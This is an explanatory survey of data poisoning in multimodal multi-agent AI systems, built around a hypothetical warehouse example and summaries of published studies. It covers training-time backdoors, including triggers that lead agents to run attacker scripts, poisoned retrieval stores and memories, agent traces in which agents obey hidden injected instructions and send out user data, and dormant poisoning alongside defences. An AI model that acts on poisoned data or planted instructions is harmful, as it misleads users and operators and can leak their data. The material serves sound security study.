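# Data poisoning in multimodal multi-agent systems

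## Poisoned data and the parts of a connected agent system

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that an AI system learns from or relies on. Such a system may learn from billions of web pages. Once in use, it may search a company's documents, take in photographs and thermometer readings, keep notes from one job to the next, and pass its conclusions to other AI systems that act on them. Someone can insert false data at any of these points. When several systems work together, a false entry in one can change a decision made by another.

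The term "data poisoning" has a broad meaning and a narrow one that covers only training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the narrow meaning. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or altering samples. It traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic.

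The broad meaning of "poisoning" came in with agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, once titled its *LLM03* entry "Training Data Poisoning". Its later entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, dropped "training" from the title and covers manipulated pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that software uses to compare pieces of text, so this definition already comes close to covering document search.) In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, with an entry called "Memory & Context Poisoning". *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) uses "poisoning" in the same broad sense, for malicious records in an agent's memory and for false information in the databases the agent searches.

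The term "data poisoning" is not yet used consistently. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list still separates data and model poisoning from prompt injection and from weaknesses in embeddings. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly distinguishes poisoning from run-time manipulation, and says that the NIST and OWASP schemes each cover only part of the field.

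One workable approach is to keep "poisoning" as the broad term and divide it by whether the model itself changes. Training-time poisoning corrupts training or fine-tuning data and so changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Run-time poisoning corrupts the documents, memories, tool outputs or readings that a model uses afterwards, without changing the weights. The distinction matters most for repair, because an operator can delete a false document and then has to look for anything the agents copied from it, while deleting a bad training example does not change a model that has already learned from it.

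### Five agents in a cold store

An agent is a model that can use tools, keep state and take actions towards a goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe a loop in which a program prompts a model, carries out what the output calls for, such as a search or a function call, and puts the result into the next prompt. A multi-agent system is several agents that work on one job by passing messages or sharing memory and tools.

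A hypothetical warehouse receives chilled medicines and must decide whether to release or hold each pallet. It runs five agents.

- The image agent examines photographs from a camera over the loading bay.
- The text agent reads the delivery note and searches a retrieval store, a collection of documents from which it picks material to put before its model. The storage rules for every product are in there.
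- The sensor agent reads the temperature logger that travelled with the pallet.
- The coordinator hands out the work and draws a conclusion from the reports. It is thus both an orchestrator, which divides and delegates a task, and an aggregator, which concludes from what other agents report. Larger systems may give these roles to different agents.
- The acting agent carries out the decision in the warehouse's stock software.

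The first three are sub-agents, since each does one part of the task and reports back. They and the coordinator share an agent memory, which stores records that the agents write during their work and read in later tasks. Photographs, text and temperature signals are three modalities, or kinds of input.

In a clean delivery, the image agent reports unbroken seals and reads a lot number off the label. The text agent matches that number to the delivery note, finds the product's storage rule and reports a permitted range of 2 to 8 °C. The sensor agent reports a highest reading of 6.4 °C. The coordinator reads a note in the shared memory that this carrier's recent deliveries passed, and combines the three reports into one description of the pallet, a step called fusion. Since 6.4 is below 8, it instructs the acting agent to release the goods. It then records the carrier, product and outcome in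 the shared memory for use with the next delivery.

The topology, meaning the pattern of who passes messages to whom, is a star with the coordinator in the middle, but the sub-agents can also influence one another through the shared memory. Their three reports mostly don't overlap. Only the text agent supplies the limit of 8 °C and only the sensor agent supplies the 6.4 figure, so if either number is false, the other two reports won't contradict it. Using several modalities can help catch a false value only if at least two of them provide evidence about the same fact.

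Outside data enters this small system in more places than the diagram of an ordinary delivery would suggest:

| Entry point | What comes in | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of each model | Web pages, bought collections, contributed examples | Training time |
| Models from a supplier | Weights that someone else trained | Training time |
| Camera | Whatever stands in front of it, printed words included | Run time |
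| Delivery note | Text that the sender wrote | Run time |
| Retrieval store | Manufacturers' sheets, staff uploads | Run time |
| Temperature logger | Readings from a device in the carrier's hands | Run time |
| Stock software and other tools | Replies that may draw on other firms' systems | Run time |
| Shared memory | The agents' own summaries of everything above | Run time, in later tasks |
| Logs kept for retraining | Old readings and decisions | Run time first, then training time |

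These points make up the attack surface, along with messages between agents if an outsider can forge them. OWASP lists that risk separately as insecure inter-agent communication. Memory is easy to overlook because its entries look like the system's own work. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, controlling who can write to it and checking what the agents retrieve from it.

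### Neighbouring attacks and where they overlap

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or misbehaves. In the warehouse, an attacker could slightly change the pixels in a photograph of a broken seal so that the image agent reports the seal as whole, though a person would still see the break. The damage comes from the model's own error and is normally limited to that one input. NIST classifies this as evasion, an attack on a model in use, separately from poisoning.

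Sensor spoofing gives a sensor a false signal or replaces its readings with false ones. For example, a carrier could pack the logger in ice while the medicines warm up. Even a flawless model would be misled, because the number it receives is wrong. The NIST taxonomy's index of attack types has no entry for sensor spoofing. In the broad vocabulary, it is a form of run-time poisoning, because a later decision relies on the corrupted reading.

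Indirect prompt injection puts instructions into content that an agent reads. For example, a delivery note might contain a line, invisible to staff, that tells the text agent to report every pallet as compliant. A false storage rule in the retrieval store instead gives the agent a wrong limit, which it treats as correct. A filter that looks for commands in documents would miss this kind of poisoning, because a table with one altered number contains no commands.

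The categories still overlap. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoned knowledge bases as indirect prompt injection because both require what they call resource control, the ability to change material that a model will take in at run time. They add that language models receive data and instructions through one channel, which is why text from a document can work as a command. Their classification is reasonable given the shared access requirement, but the attack can also be called poisoning because the false record persists and misleads every later task that retrieves it. An injection can also cause poisoning, for instance when a hidden instruction makes an agent save a false note to memory.

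Run-time corruption can also become training-time poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent data because a plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected teaches the detector to accept them, and a real attack later passes unnoticed. If the warehouse retrained its sensor agent on last year's logs, the iced logger's readings, which had already misled the system at run time, would also poison the agent's training.

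A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The attacker usually has to corrupt the training data first and then get the trigger into the model's input when the model is in use.

### What attackers can reach and what they want

Attackers need the least access when they publish poisoned data on the open web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training, and nobody reads through a collection that large. Some public datasets list links instead of storing copies of the content, so whoever buys one of the linked domains can change what later downloads contain. An agent that searches the web at run time can also retrieve the same page.

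Some attackers are contributors. Developers who fine-tune models on example answers or human ratings may collect them from many people. A contributor doesn't always control how the developer labels the material. For example, anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect malware samples, but the platform decides whether to mark it as malicious. Researchers call an attack without control over the labels clean-label poisoning. In the warehouse, every carrier is a contributor by design because it supplies the delivery note and the logger, and a carrier whose lorry broke down has a motive to poison the data.

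Write access to a shared folder is a more direct route. If the text agent's retrieval store indexes that folder, anyone who can save a file there can put a false storage rule where the agent may retrieve it, without any machine-learning skill. An employee or a supplier's engineer may also be able to access the training sets, weights and memory.

An attacker's knowledge of a system can vary independently of their access to it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, while in a black-box attack they can do little except send inputs and look at outputs. Some attacks fall between the two. White-box tests are useful for finding the worst case, but a high success rate in one is weak evidence that an outsider could succeed by planting poisoned data on a web page.

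An attacker's crudest aim is to make the whole system perform worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which researchers added long runs of words from legitimate mail to training examples of spam. The filter then blocked so much real mail that it was nearly useless. An attacker could do the same to the warehouse system by making it hold undamaged pallets until the staff switched it off. Such attacks tend to be easy to detect because they lower ordinary accuracy figures.

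A targeted error is much harder to notice, because the attacker only wants the system to pass one product or one carrier's pallets, and performance on everything else stays normal. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. With a backdoor, the attacker can also choose when the error occurs, for example by putting a certain sticker on the pallets they want passed. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect either attack, since a test set may contain few or none of the affected inputs.

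### Attack success rate

Most experiments on poisoning report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = eligible trials in which the attacker gets the intended result ÷ all eligible trials

The measured success rate depends on how "eligible" and "intended result" are defined. Suppose a tester puts one false document into the warehouse's retrieval store that gives the temperature limit as 15 °C instead of the correct 8 °C, then runs 200 deliveries. In 160 of them the goods stayed cold, so releasing them is correct with or without the poison. The other 40 arrived at between 9 and 14 °C, and without the poison the system holds all 40. With it, the text agent retrieves the false document in 16 of these 40 deliveries and reports the false limit in 12, and the acting agent releases 8 warm pallets.

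| What counts as success | Which trials are eligible | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm pallet released | All 200 deliveries | 8/200 = 4% |
| Warm pallet released | The 40 warm deliveries | 8/40 = 20% |
| Warm pallet released | The 16 warm deliveries where the agent retrieved the document | 8/16 = 50% |
| Text agent reports the false limit | The same 16 | 12/16 = 75% |

All four figures describe the same attack on the same system. The 4% depends on how often warm goods arrive, which is rare in this test and would vary with the weather. The 20% is the rate a warehouse manager would want to know, because it measures how often a pallet that should be held gets out. The 50% does not account for the difficulty of getting the document retrieved. The 75% covers only the first agent's output, before the coordinator can reject it. In a multi-agent system, a rate like this can badly overstate the harm.

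Success rates measured over few trials are also imprecise. With 8 successes in 16 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%.

Backdoor tests should also exclude inputs for which the attacker's target answer is already correct. If a trigger is meant to make an image classifier answer "intact", for example, pictures of intact seals should not count, because a healthy model gives that answer anyway. Attack success rate is the wrong measure for general degradation, which is better measured by the drop in accuracy relative to a clean system. Readers also need to know what fraction of the data the attacker poisoned, since one false document among ten is a very different attack from one among a million. Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers on defences against evasion and poisoning are "routinely incomparable" because they rest on different assumptions and methods,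 and using different denominators is one easy way to make results incomparable.

Early warnings about connected agents often included no such rate. *Security in Agentic and Multiagent Systems*, an INFORMS article of 20 March 2025 by Wrick Talukdar of Amazon Web Services, named healthcare, finance, transportation and defence as sectors where these systems needed protection. Talukdar used the term "data poisoning" in the narrow sense, gave wrong diagnoses as an example of the harm, and warned that attacks on coordination could set off cascading failures in energy grids or drone fleets. The article does not measure how far a false input travels from one agent to the next. Its nearest figure, a 35% reduction in the impact of malicious agents, is cited from a 2024 study of a defence.

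## Poison in the training data of vision and language models

Researchers have since measured the success rates of training-time poisoning, which those early warnings lacked. They mostly used models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, because outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without the poison.

### How a few bad examples change a model

Training makes a very large number of small corrections to a model's weights. The training software runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs differ from those in the examples. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software handles false examples the same way as true ones. If a document has a rare phrase followed by nonsense, the correction makes the model slightly more likely to produce nonsense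 after that phrase. Documents without the phrase do little to undo this, which is probably why a few bad examples can have a lasting effect among millions of good ones.

The usual mathematical description has two levels. The attacker picks the poison, and the trainer then minimises the loss on everything in the training set:

attacker: choose P to minimise A(θ*(P))

trainer: θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of L(z; θ) over all examples z in D ∪ P

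D is the clean data and P is the poison, which the attacker has to keep small. θ is the model's weights, z is a training example, and L(z; θ) is the loss on that example. θ*(P) is the weights the trainer ends up with. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants.

The attacker's aim determines A. If the aim is to degrade the model generally, A falls as the model's errors on ordinary inputs rise. If the aim is a targeted error, A measures the model's behaviour on chosen inputs, such as photographs of one carrier's pallets, and usually includes a penalty for changing anything else. If the aim is a backdoor, A measures behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger, with a penalty for odd behaviour without it.

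Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate P. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, replace the whole training run with a single step:

A(θ₀ − η(g_D + g_P)) ≈ A(θ₀) − η g_A · (g_D + g_P)

Here θ₀ is the starting weights and η is the step size. The three g terms are gradients, the directions in which the loss on the clean data, the loss on the poison and A rise fastest. The attacker can influence only g_P, so the best poison is data whose gradient points the same way as g_A. Training that lowers the loss on such data also lowers A. The calculation requires the starting weights, which anyone can download for an open model. Many attackers could skip the calculation and write examples of the behaviour they want.

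### 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this simpler approach on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They poisoned only the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. At every size, the standard run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount.

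Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test for this behaviour, the researchers had the models continue 300 prompts with the trigger and, as a control, without it. They compared the two sets of continuations by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the control text stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents.

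The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up such a share.

| Model size | Tokens in the standard run | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
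| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The same 250 documents worked on a larger model whose training corpus was more than 20 times the size, which suggests that success does not depend on the share of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

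They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which they planted by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. This time they added a control, phrases that resembled the trigger, which rarely caused the switch. They also poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

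Poisoned fine-tuning data also weakened the safeguards of GPT-4o, a newer commercial model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Bowen and colleagues in which fine-tuning on data with 2% poison reduced the model's refusal rate from 94% to 4%.

The figure of 250 documents comes from narrow tests, however. Anthropic's announcement described the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Gibberish output is easy to plant and to notice. An attacker who wants an agent to approve one supplier's invoices needs a more specific backdoor, and Souly and colleagues left open whether that would take more documents. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models, and the models they trained from scratch never went through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

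### What later training removes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers. They often add reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Clean data at these stages might overwrite the poison. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

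Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining through all the later training stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a command line. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking prose that stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a script that the attacker controls. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued this command for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Models trained without poison never issued it, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

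Hu and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the agent's 32 attempts at it contained the command, so the 92.7% is not the chance that any one job goes wrong. An average rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce that figure. Their reason for the measure is sound, since a deployed agent would see the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The result also depended heavily on the trigger and the amount of poison. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to insert into the agent's input, the rate was 10.5% at the full 0.1% of poison, or roughly 500,000 documents. It fell to 1.4% in a single training run where Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents. A backdoor that makes an agent act and survives later training therefore seems to need far more poison than one that produces gibberish, though the two studies differ in too many ways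 for a direct comparison.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models retained less of the poison's effect after clean instruction tuning. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included short passages favouring one company over a competitor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning reduced this 19-point gap to under 3 points, but reduced a similar gap in the smallest model only to about 7.

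The trends may be opposite because the teams planted different kinds of poison. Instruction tuning trains a model on many ordinary questions, which could remove a general bias. The tuning data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, so tuning is unlikely to correct the model's response to it.

### Pictures with the wrong words

A vision-language model learns from paired data which words belong to which pictures. CLIP, an influential early model, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025). Its contrastive training turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, moving the lists of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. If an attacker pairs photographs of broken seals with the caption "intact seal", training moves the lists for broken seals towards the list for that caption. Every agent built on the model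 may inherit the error.

Early attacks on contrastive models, such as one that Carlini and Terzis published in 2022, replaced captions with stock phrases for the target class. These phrases often fit their images poorly, so a person checking the data could spot them. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) accounts for the background content of the poisoned text, and its attack success rate reached 95.83%.

Shadowcast, an attack from 2024, targeted a later stage, in which developers teach a vision-language model to follow instructions about images. Jian and Yang describe its poison as image-text pairs that a person cannot tell apart from clean ones. Their own 2026 attack targets preference training, where each example consists of an image, a question, a better answer and a worse answer. The attacker changes only the pixels, too slightly for a person to see, and leaves the text and ranking correct, so a reviewer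 checking the rankings would approve every poisoned example. In one task, the attacker wanted the trained model to misidentify one politician as another in new, unaltered photographs. Across the tasks, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned.

A mismatch between picture and text can also be the trigger. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), the backdoor activates when the text does not match an object or colour in the picture. The attack worked on four vision-language models and remained highly effective when only 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. This is a problem for anyone who relies on one modality to check another. In the warehouse, a delivery note that disagrees with the photograph is a warning sign, but a model with this kind of backdoor would misbehave when given that mismatch.

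Some of these attacks are impractical for an outsider who can contribute only a few images. *TokenSwap* (2025), which teaches models to swap the subject and object of a caption, uses a default poison rate of 50%. Normally, only someone who controls most of the fine-tuning process, such as a dishonest model supplier, could achieve that rate.

Poisoning can make a model leak its training data as well as make errors, which is serious for models trained on patient records. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker added 100 poisoned samples to the training data of three open vision-language models for each of 100 secrets in that data. The extraction rate rose from between 1% and 7% to 98%, while validation accuracy stayed the same.

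### Harm that appears only after fine-tuning

Dormant poisoning defeats the tests a company can run on a downloaded model before using it. The attacker, who supplies the model, trains it to behave safely at release but harmfully after the customer fine-tunes it, even on clean data. The input does not need to contain a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues developed the method in 2026 for models that answer in text, and Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) extended it to agents in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*.

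During the poisoning, the attacker's software simulates the customer's future fine-tuning by repeatedly fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on harmless tasks and checking which action the copy would take. It then adjusts the original model so that it still takes the safe action while the copy takes the harmful one. The software also adds random noise to the weights, so that the result depends less on which data the customer uses.

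Lee and colleagues planted three harmful behaviours at once in each of four open models. The table gives the share of test tasks in which the agent took the harmful action. The tasks came from simulated benchmarks.

| Model | At release | After clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, language agent | 1.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, language agent | 0.3% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
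| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, multimodal agent | 10.5% | 81.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, multimodal agent | 9.6% | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Their defence, LookAhead Defense, exploits the attacker's need to keep the released model well-behaved. The customer records how the model responds to 50 harmful requests and has the same model rewrite each request into a harmless version. Before every fine-tuning step, the software estimates where the step would take the weights and computes:

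total loss = task loss + μ × average of [max(0, δ) + max(0, δ′)]

δ is the predicted rise in the loss of the recorded response to the harmful request, so it is positive when safe behaviour is about to weaken. δ′ is the predicted fall in the loss of that same response to the harmless version, so it is positive when the model is about to start refusing reasonable requests. Both are relative to the released model, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If neither change is about to happen, fine-tuning continues without a penalty.

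The defence barely reduced ordinary performance, with Qwen3-4B scoring 85.5% on normal tasks with it and 85.9% without it. The defence was less effective against harms that the attacker had not trained for. On a separate benchmark, Granite's rate of harmful actions rose from 26% at release to 83% after fine-tuning, and the defence brought it back to 26%. A rival defence, Lisa, reduced Granite's harmful actions slightly more but lowered its ordinary performance by 11 points. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The customer also still needs a suitable set of harmful requests, which Lee and colleagues took from public safety benchmarks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) concerns a similar attack on pretrained vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for other models.

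### From one agent's work to the next agent's training

An attacker who controls only a web page or a tool can also poison training data. Developers often train a small, cheap agent on traces, which record what a larger agent observed and did at each step. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's replies while a larger agent was producing traces. In some traces, the agent obeyed and sent a user's information to an outside server. Those traces then entered the smaller agent's training data as examples of good work.

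The experiments used two benchmarks, one with simulated shop tools and one with simulated websites. Poisoned traces made up 5% of the training data for the shop benchmark and 2.3% for the web benchmark. Before training, the smaller agent obeyed the hidden instruction in 17% of the shop tasks and 41% of the web tasks. After training, it obeyed in 100% and about 92%. The agent also became better at its normal job, completing 44% of the shop tasks instead of 23%, so a developer who checked only the completion rate would have seen an improvement.

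Training had thus turned an occasional run-time failure into a consistent one. In the warehouse, one carrier's hidden line in a delivery note could have the same effect on a cheaper text agent trained on last year's traces.

Screening the traces helps less than its detection rate suggests, because the attack's success rate jumps once the data contains enough poisoned traces. When Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned traces directly into the shop data, 40 of them had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1% and 100 gave 97%. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web traces but would have left more than 370 in the data, and 225 had been enough for the attack to start working in the web setting.

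Later clean training did not help either. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean shop tasks left the attack success rate of a directly poisoned agent at 99.6%, because the reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task. In separate tests, fine-tuning backdoored agents on clean examples left the rate above 90% in simulated airline tasks and at 100% in the web tasks. But those last tests started from models trained on 25% to 50% poisoned data, which probably made the backdoor harder to remove.

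### The Pravda network

The Pravda network appears to be a real-world attempt to influence models through web content. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual language model, summarises the case. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. They concluded that it apparently aimed mainly to flood the training data of language models rather than to reach human readers. In an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

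The audit is evidence that these claims reach users, but not that the models learned them in training. A chatbot may have learned a claim from its training data, or it may have found it in a web search just before answering. Only the first would be training-time poisoning. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, cites a March 2025 report by the Digital Forensic Research Lab on citations of the network in Wikipedia, in language models and on X. A link to one of the network's pages in a chatbot's answer usually suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page. A link in Wikipedia could affect both training and retrieval, because developers train on Wikipedia and agents search it.

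To demonstrate an effect on training, an investigator would have to find the articles in a model's training data and then show that a comparable model without them repeats the claims less often, with web search switched off for both. Publishing millions of articles does not settle even the first part. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on other people's web pages would survive the journey into a training set. They simulated the planting on stored copies of pages, so as not to harm real sites:

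0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In their sample, 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Text in automated advertisements had practically no chance of reaching the final data, because the crawler's plain text did not include it. The Pravda network owns its sites and so doesn't need comment sections, but its articles still have to get through extraction and filtering, and filters differ between developers.

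TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's domains from their training data. This prevents the model from training directly on those sites, though copies of the same claims on other sites may remain in the data. The exclusion does not affect what a model retrieves through web search.

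## Poison in the documents, memories and tools that agents read

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim that its developer kept out of the training data. An agent can pick up false claims the same way from company documents, its own notes and the output of other software.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

Most retrieval stores compare embeddings. Software computes these lists of numbers for all documents in advance, and for each question when it arrives. It then scores every document by its similarity to the question:

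score(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Q is the question and T is a document. f_Q and f_T are the models that turn each into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar the two lists are. The software puts the k highest-scoring documents (k is often five) in the model's prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Web search engines rank pages by other means, but the agent still gets a short list of results.

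This procedure doesn't test whether a document is true. A false rule for storing a vaccine is as on-topic as the real one, so it can score equally well.

A planted document has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived for this kind of system. The search has to return it, and the model has to believe it, in the loose sense that the answer follows it and not the other documents in the prompt. If the document has no effect unless the search returns it, the attack success rate is a product:

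P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed | retrieved)

In the warehouse test with the false 15 °C limit, P(retrieved) was 16/40 and P(believed | retrieved) was 8/16, so the document was both retrieved and believed in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. Halving either probability would reduce this rate to 10%. The operator could lower P(retrieved), for example, by restricting who can save files to the folder, or lower P(believed | retrieved) by having the coordinator compare the limit with the one printed on the box.

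### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Each text supported a specific false answer. The attacker could not see the collection or query either the search model or the language model. On 100 factual questions, Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer 97% of the time. Less complete versions of the attack show why both conditions matter:

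| Planted texts | Average share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question but make no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Make the false claim but are not tailored to the search | 48% | 69% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% |

The size of the collection offered almost no protection, because a planted text only has to outscore the few passages closest to the question. But the 97% comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker, who planted five texts while the system retrieved five, so the model received almost nothing except planted material. The 69% is more informative about a model that also receives genuine sources. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When they checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

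*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, down from five in the original attack, and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *MutMem* (2026) repeated the original attack on a different system with its defence switched off, and planted text reached the top five results for 94 of 100 questions. That system searched only 100 candidate passages per question, and the 94% figure measures only whether planted text was retrieved, not whether it changed the answers.

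PoisonedRAG changes the answer to a chosen question for everyone who asks it. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) builds the run-time equivalent of a backdoor. It searches for a short trigger that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, and plants examples of harmful behaviour there. The agent then retrieves those examples when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. The attacker needs both write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into a request, which is difficult for an outsider.

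AgentPoison tested its attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-record agent, using GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 models. For the driving agent, it planted 20 poisoned records among about 23,000. Accuracy on requests without the attack's trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

*AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate above 80% in its abstract, but in its results only the retrieval rate is that high. In 81.2% of trials, every example the agent retrieved was planted. When this happened, the agent chose the planted action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm, such as a simulated collision, occurred in 62.6% of all trials.

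Even the 62.6% is hard to interpret. In one configuration of the health-record agent with LLaMA 3, retrieval succeeded 96.7% of the time and the planted action followed in 7.7% of those cases, or about 7% of all cases, but Chen and colleagues report an end-to-end rate of 68.9%. The same agent handled only 32.8% of ordinary requests correctly before any attack, so some of the harm counted may have been its usual failures. The results table doesn't include an end-to-end rate for unattacked agents, which would show whether this was so.

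These tests used text. A store can also hold pictures if its embedding model places pictures and words in one space, as CLIP does, and the same two conditions then apply to a planted picture. *MemVenom* (2026) extends the trigger method to web agents with multimodal memories. With a few poisoned entries in memory, the agent reliably retrieved them when the trigger appeared in what it observed and seldom retrieved them otherwise.

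### Research agents and pages that anyone can edit

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the store themselves. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined how well an outsider could poison such agents through the open web. Deep-research agents split a user's question into many web searches, often divided among several agents, and write a report with citations. An attacker cannot predict those searches, and a new page may never appear in the results.

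However, the attacker can add a comment to a page that already appears. Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The systems also retrieved the same few pages repeatedly, even though they ran many searches. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

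Zhang and colleagues altered the search results before they reached the agents and left the live pages unchanged, to avoid misleading real users. For each topic, they picked the user-written page that a system retrieved most often and added to its search snippet about 13 words recommending an invented product or business. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Altered page retrieved | Invented name in the report, given retrieval | Invented name in the report, all runs |
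|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Apart from rounding, the last column is the product of the other two. The 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column, which counts only runs where the search returned the page. Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%, mainly because the agents were more likely to find at least one of them.

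Both probabilities depended heavily on the topic. No system retrieved the chosen page for questions about weight-loss supplements, where few user-written pages recur. When STORM retrieved the altered page, its reports always included an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

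The design of each system also mattered. In Co-STORM, several agents converse and build a shared knowledge base, and every altered snippet that the search returned ended up in it. Once one agent cites a snippet, the others can use it for the rest of the task. OmniThink selects the passages most similar to each part of its report, which filtered out some of the planted text.

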